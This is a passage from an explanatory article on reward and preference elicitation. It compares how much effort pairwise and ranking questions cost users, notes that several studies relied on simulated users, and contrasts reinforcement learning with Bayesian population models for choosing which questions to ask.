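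But the questions take different amounts of effort to answer. Regan and Boutilier's user judges one reward at a time, while the other method's user has to rank the rewards first and then compare two lists of fractional counts in each question.

The researchers disagree about which kind of question is easier to answer. The Interactive Value Iteration paper says that questions about whether a reward reaches some amount can be difficult. Regan and Boutilier consider them a good starting point because they need only a yes or no, and describe direct comparisons of policies as demanding. Both experiments used simulated users, so neither shows which kind people find easier. If comparing two bags took a person more than three times as long as judging one reward, the method with 66 questions would be slower.

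Rankings are also hard to count because one ranking can require several comparisons. The first Amsterdam expert answered 22 pairwise questions but only 8 ranking questions. The ranking started with two settings and added one each round, so eight rounds produced a sorted list of nine. Sorting nine items by comparing pairs takes at least 19 comparisons in the worst case, so the expert may have made nearly as many judgements as with the pairwise questions. The second expert answered 20 pairwise questions, while that expert's 12 ranking rounds produced a list of 13, which takes at least 33 comparisons in the worst case. The two experts averaged about 10 seconds per pair and 24 seconds per ranking.

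It would be fairer to compare the methods by seconds per answer than by number of questions, but most of the studies in the table couldn't measure this because they used programs in place of human users.

### Questions that other people answered

Some methods need few answers from a new user because they were already trained on data from other people. Shenfeld and colleagues, for example, needed 10 to 20 answers from each new user, but they had first learned their base reward functions from many earlier comparisons. A developer without such a dataset can't use the same method with so few questions.

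The amount of training the software needs beforehand depends on how it learns to ask questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares two ways of training it on a population of users. With reinforcement learning, the software interviews one user after another and tries to discover which sequences of questions work. It gets several answers in each interview but learns only from a single score at the end for how well the final response suited the user. With 20 possible questions and five per interview, there are about 1.9 million possible sequences. The paper argues that the software has to explore a large share of them, even with unlimited access to simulated users.

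The alternative is to learn a model of how preferences vary across the population, for instance that people who want short answers also tend to want few examples. The software then learns from every answer a user gives, instead of from only one score per interview. It can use Bayes' rule to choose questions for the next user, so it doesn't have to discover good sequences of questions by trial and error.
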